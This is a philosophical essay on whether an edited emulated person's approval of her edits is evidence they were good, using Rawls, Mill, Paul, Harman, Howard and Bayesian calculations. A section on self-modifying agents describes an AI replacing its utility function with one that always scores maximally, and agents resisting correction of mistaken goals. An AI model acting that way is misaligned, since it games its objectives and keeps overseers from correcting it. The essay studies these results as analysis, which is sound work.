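Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that defining a person's good as what she would prefer if fully informed is unworkable. To be fully informed, she would need to know what every life open to her was like from the inside. In *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument, the writer Gwern describes two ways she might learn this. She could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but she would then bring knowledge to the later lives that an ordinary person living them would lack, so they would feel different to her. Or she could forget each life before she began the next, but her verdicts from inside different lives might then conflict, and it is unclear how she should choose among them once her memories returned.

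The philosopher Connie Rosati raised a similar difficulty. Norlin (1995), reviewing her *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains that choosing licorice ice cream over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged, whereas choosing whether to live attentively and with sympathy for other people, or in "resolute obtuseness", means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so chameleon-like that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

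The best reply is that a judge can be useful without being perfect. Gwern points out that Sobel's argument loses its force if the adviser can make mistakes, and reports Stephen Campbell's suggestion that the adviser compare lives in pairs and accept a rough ranking, as people do in ordinary life. Some pairs may have no definite ranking. Ana has only two conditions to compare, and after Edit A they differ in one respect. People make comparisons like this when they start wearing glasses or stop working nights, and doctors ask patients for them after brain treatments. Sobel's argument is a serious problem for a theory that defines a person's good by the verdict of a perfect adviser, but it gives little reason to distrust Ana's report on Edit A.

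Edit B brings the problem back on a small scale. Someone who has got over an infatuation can often remember all of it, including the hours spent waiting for the phone to ring, but no longer see why it mattered so much. The edited Ana might remember her sister's calls the same way. Gwern also mentions Anton Tupa's view that a judge could assess a life from facts about it without adopting the point of view of the person living it. Ana could read her old diary and learn that the calls were the best part of her week, but she would still have to decide, with her weaker attachment, how much that should count.

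### Why the verdict should matter to the earlier Ana

Even if the edited Ana could compare the two conditions perfectly, Rosati would still ask why her verdict should have any authority over the earlier Ana. Rosati argues that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about, and a person may not care what her adviser, an imaginary and fully informed version of herself, wants. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser has to empathise with the friends to understand how uncomfortable this makes them, but if the woman lacks empathy, she may not care what the adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her loves it. According to Shemmer, Rosati also worries that full information would change a person so much that we couldn't be sure she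 hadn't acquired repugnant traits.

Rosati gives part of the answer herself when she allows that an adviser who is not quite the same person can have authority, provided that the adviser's standpoint addresses the concerns that made the original want a wider view. Beaulieu (1997), a thesis replying to Rosati, adds that a person's ideals are also among her motivations, so the theory can take account of the kind of person she wants to be. If Ana had long wanted to be a researcher who could stay with a hard problem, a favourable report on Edit A would address a concern she already had, and she could hardly dismiss it as a stranger's opinion. By the same reasoning, the edited Ana has much less authority over Edit B, because that edit went against a clear ideal the earlier Ana had about her sister.

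Shemmer proposes a condition that helps to separate the two cases. An adviser should be able, in principle, to justify her advice to the original person or to someone the original person has good reason to trust. Suppose my informed counterpart has a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require. He may want me to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for me to convert just because he wants me to. The edited Ana can defend Edit A by pointing to the work she has finished. If her only defence of Edit B is that she no longer minds the distance from her sister, she is in the convert's position. She would have a better defence if she had learned that her sister found the calls a burden, but someone could have told the earlier Ana that without editing her.

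Shemmer thinks that an ideal-adviser theory that includes this condition no longer matches our ordinary idea of well-being. The condition can still be a sensible test of advice even if it doesn't belong in a definition of well-being.

### Standards that change with the mind

Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which improves abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans. He rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond those levels, partly because it would replace the standards by which a person judges it. *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (Danaher 2014) explains the view of value behind this. Chess offers external goods, such as prize money, and internal goods, such as working out an endgame. Someone with vastly greater powers might win more prizes but lose some of what makes chess worth playing for a human. More ability could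 therefore leave a person worse off by human standards, even if she judged the change a success by her new ones.

In *Transformative change in Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, Agar (2018) uses the films in which aliens turn people into contented "pod people". He argues that a human shouldn't welcome the change even if she is convinced she will have very positive experiences as a pod alien. She may give her present attitudes priority over those she expects to have later.

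Bostrom's comparison with growing up seems to count against Agar, since parents rightly stop an eight-year-old from marrying or joining the army because the adult she becomes will know better. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar (2014) replies that most children want to grow up, so their adult selves have authority over their choices now. But an adult who does not expect radical enhancement can reject the authority of an enhanced judge who finds her love for her husband, or her lifelong passion for Jane Austen, worthless. Agar adds that a gradual change would not necessarily be acceptable, because people have reason to resist gradual dementia too.

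Ana's edits are moderate by Agar's definition, so his argument does not apply to her directly. But Davies (2017), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, restates it in terms of what matters to a particular person rather than to humans in general. People do not leave a friend for someone who offers more companionship, because they want the companionship of this friend, with whom they share a history. An edit that weakened such a bond could be a serious loss even if the person's abilities stayed well within the human range. Davies thinks Agar is too quick to apply his argument to everyone, because some people care less about their relationships and might reasonably accept the loss. Ana's refusal suggests that she is not one of them where her sister is concerned.

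Agar's critics have two good replies. A review of Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that segregationists in the American South also saw change as a threat to their fundamental values. Earlier standards can be wrong, so they should not prevail just because they came first. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) argues that our present values already include some openness to changing them. People who train as doctors or become parents expect their priorities to shift, and many want them to. Blackford still recommends moving towards radical enhancement in small steps, because nobody has yet gone through it who could guide others.

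Blackford's reply supports Edit A, since Ana had not ruled it out and may well have been open to it. It doesn't support Edit B, because she had said where her openness stopped. The comparison with segregation could support Edit B only if something were wrong with Ana's attachment. We can explain why segregation was wrong by describing what it did to people, without relying on the fact that later generations were content to live without it. A defender of Edit B would need a similar explanation of why Ana was wrong to love her sister as much as she did.

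### Mill's test applied to Ana

To be a competent judge of Edit A, Ana has to remember what it was like to be distractible. She should remember how it felt to lose the thread of an argument, and also whatever was good about being distractible, such as the stray thoughts that occasionally led somewhere or the relief of an interruption. She must still be able to enjoy those things. If she can enjoy an idle afternoon and still prefers her new concentration, her preference is the kind Mill had in mind. If the edit had made idleness unbearable, her preference for work would be much weaker evidence in the edit's favor.

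She must also still be able to feel the losses the edit might have caused. Suppose after Edit A she worked such long hours that she stopped calling her sister. She would still miss her sister as much as before, and could weigh that against the proofs she had finished.

Mill saw that people can lose this ability. He said that some people who have known the higher pleasures give them up for lower ones because the capacity for nobler feelings easily dies from lack of use. In his view, they turn to the lower pleasures because they cannot get any others or can no longer enjoy them. He doubted that anyone who remained equally susceptible to both had ever calmly preferred the lower. His point applies to Edit B even if love does not rank above concentration. Ana remembers being close to her sister, but she is less susceptible to that closeness than she was. She can still judge whether she concentrates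 better and whether her working days are more satisfying. She is a poorer judge of whether the improvement was worth the loss, although she keeps some of her attachment and can still partly appreciate what she lost.

The earlier Ana does not pass Mill's test either, because she had never experienced the improved concentration, so the test doesn't show that her refusal was correct. A defender of the edited Ana could also argue that losing a feeling sometimes improves a person's judgement. We trust former smokers about smoking even though they no longer feel the craving, and someone may see a bad marriage clearly only after she has fallen out of love. Perhaps Ana's attachment to her sister distorted her judgement and Edit B removed the distortion. But many smokers want to lose the craving while they still have it, and they can point to the damage smoking does. Ana did not want to lose her love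 for her sister, and nobody has yet said what harm it was doing her.

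## Approval that the edit itself produced

The edited Ana may be a poor judge of what she lost through Edit B, but people can still learn something from a poor judge. Sceptics about later approval go further and hold that approval produced by an edit is no evidence that the edit was acceptable.

In section 39 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines two people who hold different religious or philosophical beliefs and are in full possession of their reason and will. A psychological process would convert each of them to the other's view against their wishes, and in time both would sincerely accept their new beliefs. Rawls concludes that we are still not permitted to put them through the process.

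The example comes from a passage in which Rawls defends some paternalism. He derives principles of justice from what people would agree to in an "original position", where they do not know their own talents, convictions or place in society. He thinks they would want protection against failures of their own reason, so they would let others act for them when they could not look after themselves. Anyone who acts for another person must be able to argue that the person will accept the decision once her rational powers develop or recover.

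The two believers meet that requirement, so Rawls adds two more. It must be evident that the person's reason and will have failed or are absent. The intervention must also follow the principles of justice and whatever the intervener knows about the person's more lasting aims. An intervener who knows nothing about those aims should secure what Rawls calls primary goods, such as liberty and income, which people want whatever else they want. Without these limits, Rawls says, paternalism would permit "assaults on one's convictions and character" whenever the victim was likely to agree later.

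Edit B fails both added conditions, because Ana was thinking clearly when she refused it and her love for her sister was one of her lasting aims. Rawls still requires later acceptance, so the edit would be ruled out if the engineers expected Ana to object even at her most rational. But expecting her to be glad would not be enough to allow it.

Rawls's example is more useful because it has two believers. Suppose a Catholic and a Buddhist each convert to the other's faith, and both are glad. If their gladness showed that each had moved to a better faith, each faith would be better than the other. Perhaps each new faith happened to suit its convert better, but that would be quite a coincidence. Besides, if the process ran a second time, both would be glad to have their original faiths back.

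### How much her answer can tell

Approval can be good evidence even if the edit caused it. A good hearing aid causes its wearer's approval by letting her hear, which is why her approval is good evidence. Edit A causes Ana's approval in the same way, through the proofs she now finishes. The sceptic's objection applies to edits that would have produced approval whether or not they did any good. Chwang excluded consent that came from brainwashing because it bypasses the person's reasoning, but whether approval is evidence depends only on how probable it would be if the edit did good and if it didn't.

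The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that before Ana says anything, an observer thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the edit was acceptable. "Acceptable" can mean whatever the observer likes, as long as it doesn't just mean that Ana approves. Suppose also that Ana would approve with probability 0.95 after an acceptable edit and 0.30 after an unacceptable one. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the edit was acceptable, given that she approves, is

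(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30) ≈ 0.83.

Now suppose the edit also makes her more likely to approve, with probability 0.999 after an acceptable edit and 0.95 after an unacceptable one. Her approval then raises the observer's probability that the edit was acceptable only from 0.6 to about 0.61. If she disapproves, that probability falls to about 0.03.

It is easier to see why by imagining 10,000 edits, of which 6,000 are acceptable and 4,000 are not.

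| | Approval after an acceptable edit | Approval after an unacceptable edit | Complaint after an acceptable edit | Complaint after an unacceptable edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 5,700 | 1,200 | 300 | 2,800 |
| Tilt towards approval | 5,994 | 3,800 | 6 | 200 |

With the tilt, almost everybody approves, so approval is very weak evidence that an edit was acceptable. Only 206 of the 10,000 complain, and all but six of them had an unacceptable edit. A complaint is strong evidence that the edit was unacceptable, because it was made despite the tilt. If Ana said after Edit C that the engineers had done something terrible to her, they should take her complaint very seriously.

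However, 3,800 of the 4,000 unacceptable edits produce no complaint, so engineers who waited for a complaint before worrying would miss 95 per cent of them.

A complaint is not always stronger evidence than praise. The figure of 0.03 depends on Ana almost never complaining after acceptable edits. If the edit also made her irritable, she might complain after 2 per cent of acceptable edits instead of 0.1 per cent. That would add 120 complaints to the 200 justified ones, and a complaint would lower the probability only to about 0.38. If the tilt were so strong that she was equally likely to approve whether or not the edit was acceptable, her few complaints would have unrelated causes, and neither praise nor complaint would change the observer's estimate. The sceptic would then be strictly right that approval is no evidence.

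An edit could also bias Ana towards complaining. If it left her so gloomy that she complained after 95 per cent of acceptable edits and 99.9 per cent of unacceptable ones, praise would be rare, and hearing it would raise the probability that the edit was acceptable from 0.6 to about 0.99.

Edit B needs a slightly different calculation, because it leaves Ana able to complain about most things. Suppose engineers set out to improve her concentration and are unsure whether they have also damaged something. They give a probability of 0.2 to an ordinary fault, such as poor memory, and 0.2 to a weakened attachment to her sister. She would approve with probability 0.30 if she had an ordinary fault, and 0.95 if her attachment were weakened, because the loss would no longer trouble her much. Her approval raises the probability that the edit was acceptable from 0.6 to about 0.70, but only because it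 lowers the probability of an ordinary fault from 0.20 to 0.07. The probability that the edit weakened her attachment rises slightly, from 0.20 to 0.23.

So Ana's approval can reassure the engineers about her memory while giving them a little more reason to worry about her sister. They would miss this if they treated her approval as a single verdict on the whole edit. They would do better to work out which problems she would have complained about, and check separately for the ones she wouldn't have.

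Mill hoped that consulting many judges would make up for the faults of individual ones, but that helps less here than one might expect. With the tilted figures, each approval multiplies the odds that this kind of edit is acceptable by only about 1.05. If twenty people had undergone the edit and all approved, the probability would rise from 0.6 to about 0.80, slightly less than it would after one approval without the tilt. Even that rise assumes that their answers are independent, which they probably aren't, since the same edit tilted all of them in the same direction.

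### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

Ana could face a similar problem before any edit if the engineers let her choose one. She could choose the edit her future self would rate highest, or the one she rates highest now. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied this choice for an artificial agent that can rewrite its own goals. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions still pursue them. Everitt and colleagues formalized this argument and looked for cases where it fails.

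Their agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it takes an action, observes the result and scores what has happened so far from 0 to 1. It does the scoring with a utility function, the formal version of its goals. The agent tries to maximise its expected total, in which later scores count for less:

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Here u₁ is the score at the first step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent cares about the future. Since no score exceeds 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). Along with each ordinary action, the agent can choose the utility function it will have at the next step.

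Everitt and colleagues distinguish three types of agent. A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the goals it will have at that step. A realistic agent scores the future by its present goals and correctly predicts that changing its goals will change how it acts. An ignorant agent also uses its present goals, but it predicts that it will keep choosing actions the way it does now, even if it modifies itself.

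In their example, a general-purpose agent plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. With made-up numbers, let the discount factor γ be 0.9, so that the highest possible total is 10. Suppose good chess would earn an average of 0.5 per step, for a total of 5. After the command, the agent would have no reason to play well. Suppose it would then earn only 0.1 per step by its old utility function, for a total of 1.

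The hedonistic agent scores continuing to play chess at 5 and sending the command at 10, because its new goals would give every step the maximum score, so it sends the command. The realistic agent scores sending the command at only 1, so it keeps playing chess. The ignorant agent expects to play good chess either way, so it scores both options at 5. It has no reason to prefer either option and may damage itself by accident.

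The proof for the hedonistic agent is that a goal that always returns 1 reaches the maximum total, so no other plan can beat it. The proof for the realistic agent goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent is now acting as well as possible by its original goals, and considers handing over to a successor that would act worse by those goals in some situation that might arise. It would expect a higher total from handing over to an unchanged version of itself, so it never picks the worse successor. The same reasoning applies to whichever successor it does pick, so every later version acts as well as possible by the original goals, at least in the situations the agent actually reaches.

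Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that an agent would leave its utility function alone if it changed itself only when it expected a strict improvement by its present goals. Everitt and colleagues later dropped the requirement of strict improvement. Even if their realistic agent breaks ties arbitrarily, it makes only changes that are harmless by its original goals.

These results rest on several assumptions. The agent starts out acting optimally, can make any change to itself at any time, and knows what each change would do. Its utility functions depend only on what happens in the world, so nothing penalises it for changing itself. Its changes to itself do not directly affect what it observes, and nobody else changes it.

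Ana does not fit these assumptions well, since she has no neat utility function and the engineers edit her. But the distinction between scoring by present goals and scoring by future ones applies to her directly. If she scored by her future goals, she would have most reason to choose Edit C, since it would leave her pleased with whatever followed. If she scored by her present goals and understood the edits, she could accept Edit A and would refuse the other two. Everitt and colleagues likewise want to allow useful changes, such as faster computation that leaves behaviour essentially the same. If Ana did not understand the edits, she might accept Edit B because she assumed she would go on calling her sister just as often.

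Engineers who choose an edit because Ana will be glad of it are applying the hedonistic standard on her behalf. They could do this without intending to manipulate her. Suppose they tried a hundred versions of an edit on different emulations and kept the one that got the most praise. Some versions would earn praise by improving concentration, and others by making people easier to please. Selecting for praise would favour both, and the more versions the engineers tried, the more likely they would be to find one that worked mainly by making people easier to please.

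The theorem doesn't show that present goals deserve this protection. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers gave a realistic agent the wrong goal by mistake, the agent would resist correction. If they built it to learn its goals gradually, it would want to stop learning and keep the goals it had so far. A person who judged every change to her values by her current ones could likewise refuse to give up her worst ones. So the theorem explains why someone with Ana's values would refuse Edit B, but a defender of her refusal still has to say why those values were worth keeping.

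AI companies already have to interpret approval that they helped to produce. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) hope that Claude will endorse the document's values on careful reflection. Their reasons are that endorsement is good for Claude and that merely imposed values tend to be brittle. Neither reason depends on the endorsement being evidence that the values are right. They also say they want to know if Claude comes to disagree after genuine reflection. Because Claude is trained on the document, its disagreement could be more informative than its endorsement.

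### Education also produces approval of itself

The main objection to the sceptic is that education works in much the same way. A woman who came to love music through years of childhood lessons is glad she had them, but her love of music, which the lessons gave her, shapes that judgement. If approval is never evidence when the thing approved of helped to produce it, then hardly anyone's gratitude to a parent or teacher is evidence that their upbringing or teaching was acceptable.

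The objection also applies to Ana's refusal of Edit B. Growing up with her sister gave her the attachment that made her refuse, and she would probably have refused whether or not a little more distance would have been good for her. If the probability that she would refuse was 0.95 for an acceptable edit and 0.98 for an unacceptable one, her refusal would lower the observer's probability that the edit was acceptable only from 0.6 to about 0.59. The refusal is therefore nearly as weak as her later approval as evidence about whether the edit would be good for her, though it may still settle whether the engineers had permission. A sceptic who dismisses the approval because the edit produced it can't then cite the refusal as though nothing had produced it.

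Part of the answer is that discounting a person's approval of her education does not condemn the education. Parents who teach a child to read do not need her eventual thanks to justify it, because reading will let her follow a recipe and check a contract before she signs it. The sceptic claims only that approval produced in a certain way is poor evidence, so other evidence can still count. Edit B might have such evidence in its favour, though Ana's refusal would still be an obstacle.

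Rawls says the forced conversions are wrong, but his argument relies on more than how they produced approval. Small children have not yet developed the reason and will to decide for themselves, so somebody has to decide for them, whereas his two believers could already decide for themselves. In the same passage he says that methods of education must respect these limits too, and in section 78 he says that teachers should give reasons as far as a child's understanding allows.

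The sceptic should also ask whether the person would probably have objected if things had gone badly, rather than claim that approval is worthless whenever its object caused it. Many people complain about their schools, often using critical skills they learned there. A man may read better history at thirty and realise that his school taught him the subject poorly. His approval of his mathematics lessons is some evidence that they were good, because he could have judged them poor too. A school that punished doubt and kept out every other view would be much closer to Edit C, and its former pupils' loyalty would be poor evidence that it had taught them well.

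The music lover is a harder case for this test. She might have been just as glad if her parents had sent her to football training instead, so her gladness is weak evidence of whether music was the better choice. Her approval is no better than Ana's after Edit B in that respect, yet few people would say that her parents wronged her by paying for a piano teacher. To distinguish the two cases, the sceptic has to add a condition about how the new preference arose. The girl heard the music and practised it, and she could have found it dull and asked to stop. Ana's attachment weakened without her learning anything about her sister or having a chance to resist.

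That addition goes beyond the arithmetic, because two processes could make approval equally likely even if only one gave the person any chance to judge what she was coming to care about. It also raises new difficulties, since people's preferences often adapt to what is available without any reasoning.

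## Two selves, each satisfied with its own values

On another view, there may be no fault of the kind sceptics look for in how Ana came to approve of Edit B. The edited Ana can be entirely reasonable in being glad of the edit, but her gladness may not show that it was the right choice, because if the engineers had left her alone, she would have kept ringing her sister and been glad of that, just as reasonably.

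The music lover is in the same position. She is not mistaken to be glad of her piano lessons, but if her parents had chosen football training instead, she would not have been mistaken to be glad of that either, so her gladness could not have helped them choose.

### Becoming a vampire

L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what something is like and also changes their core preferences. She calls the first an epistemic transformation and the second a personal one. Some experiences bring only an epistemic transformation. Paul had never eaten durian, a pungent Southeast Asian fruit, and thought no description could tell her how it would taste to her, but tasting it probably wouldn't change her core preferences.

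In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014), the reader imagines having one chance to become a vampire. These vampires drink the blood of cows and chickens, so becoming one wouldn't mean harming people. The reader's friends, who used to have similar interests and views, have all become vampires. They say that life has a meaning it never had before, that they would never go back, and that a mere human can't understand. Paul argues that the reader can't choose rationally by comparing what the two lives would be like, because a human can't know what a vampire's life is like. Relying only on the friends is suspect too, since they now have vampires' preferences.

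Paul doesn't dismiss testimony altogether, but she thinks it leaves out something the person choosing needs. In her view, it is best to choose based on whether one wants to discover who one would become.

Edit A is mainly an epistemic transformation, since Ana learns what it is like to hold a long proof in her head. Edit B adds a personal transformation, though a small one compared with becoming a vampire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes how love can change someone through small steps, none of them transformative by itself, so it may be hard to say how much weakening of an attachment would count. But the problem with the vampires' testimony arises whatever the size of the change, because the edited Ana judges the missed calls by her new preferences, as the vampires judge blood by theirs. And if the question is whether Ana wanted to discover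 who she would be with less love for her sister, she had already said that she didn't.

A vampire could fairly reply that the human who declines is judging only by human preferences. The example doesn't show that those preferences are the right ones.

### When a reasonable preference comes too late

Harman's defence of testimony grew out of an earlier puzzle. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) compared several arguments with the same form. In one, she is deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or go to a film. If she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, so she should work. This seems like good reasoning.

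Suppose a couple must decide whether to give their deaf baby, Stevie, a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the auditory nerve. If they decline, deafness will shape his friendships, interests and strengths. They will love the man he becomes and won't wish he had become someone utterly different. They could reason that they should decline because they will be glad they did. The fourteen-year-old girl from Harman's later paper could reason in the same way that she should have a baby now.

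Harman's other example is about changing oneself. Someone who is a little lazy, a little timid and fond of challenging authority considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. The Reserves would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and she would come to value those traits. The argument is that she should join because she would be glad she had. Harman admits that this may look like good reasoning but thinks it fails for the same reason as the arguments about Stevie and the girl.

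She sets aside cases in which the later gladness would be unreasonable or based on misleading evidence. If a drug led people to ruin their lives and feel delighted, their delight would not be puzzling. Edit C resembles that drug, while Edit B is closer to the cases that interest her, in which a person sees their situation accurately and is glad of it.

The arguments seem to rely on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she won't then be in a worse position to know or evaluate the facts. Some philosophers accept a similar principle about belief, which treats my future self as a kind of expert. If I know that tomorrow I will reasonably be 80 per cent confident that a bridge is safe, on evidence at least as good as today's, I should be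 80 per cent confident now.

Harman argues that the principle about desires is false and gives two counterexamples, the girl and Stevie's parents. Suppose the girl has already decided to conceive. She can then predict that she will love her child and reasonably prefer that he exist, but Harman thinks she should still prefer, now, to wait. Similarly, once Stevie's parents have decided against the implant, they can predict that they will reasonably be glad of that decision, but in Harman's view they should now prefer that he have the implant.

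Harman rejects one defence of the principle, that the mother's later gladness is unreasonable because love has warped her judgement. The mother can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and even that she would have been a better parent to a different child, and still not wish her son away. It would be odd to call her unreasonable for that.

Harman's explanation is that beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter does not change. What it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves and who one has become, and those change. A preference can therefore be unreasonable before a child or a character exists and reasonable afterward. The case of the paper is different because its author ought to work for the same reason she will later be glad she did, which is that things will go better if she works, so her gladness is a sign of that reason.

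The girl would also love a child she had at twenty-five, so by the same reasoning she should both conceive now and wait. Harman agrees that this exposes a problem, but it doesn't explain the problem. People who expect to be glad whatever they choose often say that they can't go wrong, yet the girl can. She also shouldn't choose whatever would make her most strongly glad. Harman imagines Mary, who is just managing with four children and knows that a fifth would leave all of them considerably worse off. If Mary had the fifth child, she would be far more intensely glad of him than she would ever be of her prudence in stopping at four.

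The most disputed premise is that deafness is worse than hearing. Harman calls her claim about what Stevie's parents should prefer controversial. She defends it by saying that deafness limits a person's possibilities and that access to deaf culture, though valuable, doesn't outweigh the loss. Many Deaf people disagree. Harman can refute Reflection for Desires without this premise. She needs only the weaker claim that Stevie's parents are not obliged to prefer that he go without the implant, and the young mother's case is a counterexample anyway. She does need the premise for her most striking conclusion, that someone can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they ought to care about. The young mother's case can't support that conclusion, because the outcome is better for her son, who would not otherwise have existed.

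The philosopher Philip Pettit suggested to Harman that her cases refute the principle only where love is involved. She answered that once the general principle has failed, nobody has a reason to believe a restricted version. That seems too quick, since the restricted version might be true of choices that don't change a person's attachments. But even the restricted version would not help the engineers, because Edit B changes an attachment.

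Edit B most resembles joining the Reserves. It changes what Ana is like and how she feels about being that way. Harman argues that future gladness is a bad guide when, for example, it would come from love for someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. If the edited Ana says she can't imagine being a woman who minded so much about a missed phone call, her gladness comes from being unable to identify with that woman.

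But if the engineers had left Ana alone, her gladness about that would have come from her love for her sister, which is also on Harman's list. So neither the edited Ana's gladness nor the unedited Ana's is a good guide to whether the edit would be best. Ana's refusal expresses what she cares about at the time of the decision, not a prediction that she will be glad. On Harman's account, a preference has to be reasonable at that time to justify the choice. Ana could still be mistaken, if the edit would be better for her in all the ways she should care about.

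### The clown with broken legs

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, thinks Harman's example of deafness is too disputed to show that the reasoning is bad, and takes a more lurid one from the journalist A. J. Liebling. An old man from the Fratellini family of circus clowns appeared on French television to explain why there were so few good young clowns. He said that when he was a child his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, but that people now disapproved of that sort of thing.

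Howard asks what parents may do to their children, not what would be best. She takes being glad of a decision to mean endorsing it, not just liking the result. If a father gambles his child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it, the child may enjoy the money and still think the gamble was indefensible. The old clown, however, seems to endorse what his father did. His father could have predicted this because he was a happy clown himself, but it was still wrong to break the boy's legs.

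She concludes that gladness about one course of action never justifies it by itself, even when nobody's character is at stake. If Harman were choosing between her paper and an evening with an old friend, she might be glad of either. The original argument is convincing because we assume she would regret going to the film. Howard also thinks Harman rules out too much. Piano lessons can shape who a child becomes, so on Harman's account parents could not justify them by appealing to the child's future gladness.

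Howard therefore adds a second condition. A person may justify doing something to someone by predicting that she will reasonably be glad it was done, provided she would also reasonably have regretted it if it hadn't been. Harman had considered a very similar principle and left open whether it was true. Working on the paper meets both conditions. Declining Stevie's implant meets only the first, and so does giving it to him, since he would reasonably be glad either way. His parents therefore have to decide on other grounds, though Howard stresses that this doesn't make the two options equally good.

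Howard acknowledges in a note that the clown's case fits the test less neatly. A boy whose father left his legs alone would be glad of that, so he too would be glad either way. She distinguishes the two outcomes by asking how each gladness would arise. Breaking the boy's legs closes off most other lives, and he might be glad only because he has made the best of what is left. The philosopher Jon Elster calls this an adaptive preference. The boy's gladness at having sound legs would not be open to that doubt. Howard thinks Stevie's parents can reasonably deny that deafness narrows his life in this way, because many of the obstacles he will meet come from how other people treat deafness.

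So in her clearest example of wrongdoing, a suspicion about where one of the preferences came from settles the matter, not the comparison of the two paths. The same is true of Edit B.

| | If the engineers make the edit | If they do not | Result of Howard's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | Reasonably glad | Reasonably sorry, if she wants to concentrate better | Justified |
| Edit B | Perhaps reasonably glad | Reasonably glad | No answer |
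| Edit C | Glad, but because the edit disposed her to be | Reasonably glad | Not justified |

The entry for Edit A is less certain than it looks. An unedited Ana would never find out what she had missed, just as Paul did not know what she was missing by not eating durian. Howard would let the engineers rely on reports from other people with similar experiences, and Ana already knows what it is like to read the same page four times. For Edit B, the engineers could follow Howard's treatment of the clown and discount the edited Ana's gladness, because it may reflect only a weaker attachment. That would favour leaving her unedited, but the engineers would need an argument about which changes in preference deserve suspicion.

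The test also has a weakness that Howard doesn't discuss. Suppose Ana's employer cuts the computing time of every researcher who declines Edit B. An unedited Ana, thinking at half speed while her project fails, might reasonably regret that the engineers had not edited her. Edit B would then pass because her employer had made the alternative worse. At the least, the test should require regret about going without the edit itself, not about a penalty for refusing it.

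The test also does not settle who may decide. Howard focuses on parents partly to set that question aside, since parents ordinarily have the authority to make choices for small children, but the engineers have no such authority over Ana.

### What a trial could measure

A randomized trial can mislead when the treatment changes the values of the people who report on it, as Paul and Healy (2018) explain in *Transformative Treatments*. This could happen if researchers tried to avoid these arguments by randomly assigning some emulations to have Edit B, leaving the others alone, and later asking them all how life was going.

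They imagine psychologists who recruit undergraduates, measure their attitudes to vampires, and have a vampire bite a randomly chosen half. The control group's attitudes stay the same. The bitten students all report richer lives, strongly favour being vampires and don't want to go back. The bite has replaced their preferences with a vampire's, but the psychologists might conclude that the students had secretly wanted to be vampires all along. Readers can recognise the replacement only because they know how vampires work, and researchers studying a real treatment usually don't have that kind of knowledge about it.

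Paul and Healy's more realistic example is an introductory economics course. Suppose randomly chosen students take it and become more selfish than the control group. The trial shows that the course caused the difference, but not whether it replaced the students' values or cleared away confusion and let them act on values they already had. Measuring their selfishness more precisely beforehand would improve the estimate of the effect but wouldn't distinguish these explanations. Asking them afterwards wouldn't either, because a student who says the course made her rational may have been thoroughly indoctrinated, and one who says it made her a different person may just be embarrassed by her earlier foolishness.

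Paul and Healy also argue that a treatment of this kind makes the control group unsuitable for comparison. Random assignment is useful because the untreated people show what would have happened to the treated people without the treatment. If the treatment replaces people's core preferences, they think the two groups no longer match in the way the comparison requires, somewhat as if someone had swapped the treated volunteers for different people.

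This second argument seems too strong if it covers everything a trial might measure. The unedited emulations would still show how many proofs the edited ones would have finished without the edit, and how often they would have called their families. Answers that depend on what people care about are harder to compare. Suppose the edited group rates its family life at 8 out of 10 and the unedited group rates it at 7. The higher rating could mean that the edited emulations get on better with their relatives, or that they no longer want much from them.

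Engineers would need the trial only if they didn't already know whether an edit weakened attachments, and the volunteers' ratings would be a poor way to find out. Running an edited and an unedited copy of Ana side by side would allow a comparison that no human trial can make for a single person, but each copy might still prefer her own condition.

### "As judged by themselves"

A similar problem came up in public policy. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the "nudge", which steers people towards an option without removing any others, such as by putting healthy dishes at the top of a menu. They proposed that a nudge is acceptable if it makes people better off as judged by themselves. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that this standard gives no single answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy with whichever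 option they chose. They suggest that welfare might settle such cases, though they have serious doubts about whether the possible lives can be compared.

In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) describes someone who would rather stay childless, but the government nudges them into adopting. The new parent bonds with the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge was legitimate by Thaler and Sunstein's standard. That verdict seems wrong. Their standard relies on the judgment of someone who has all the relevant evidence and reasons without error, but this doesn't help, because the parent's love for the child isn't an error that better reasoning would remove. Likewise, Ana would still have her weaker attachment after Edit B even if she were perfectly informed and logical.

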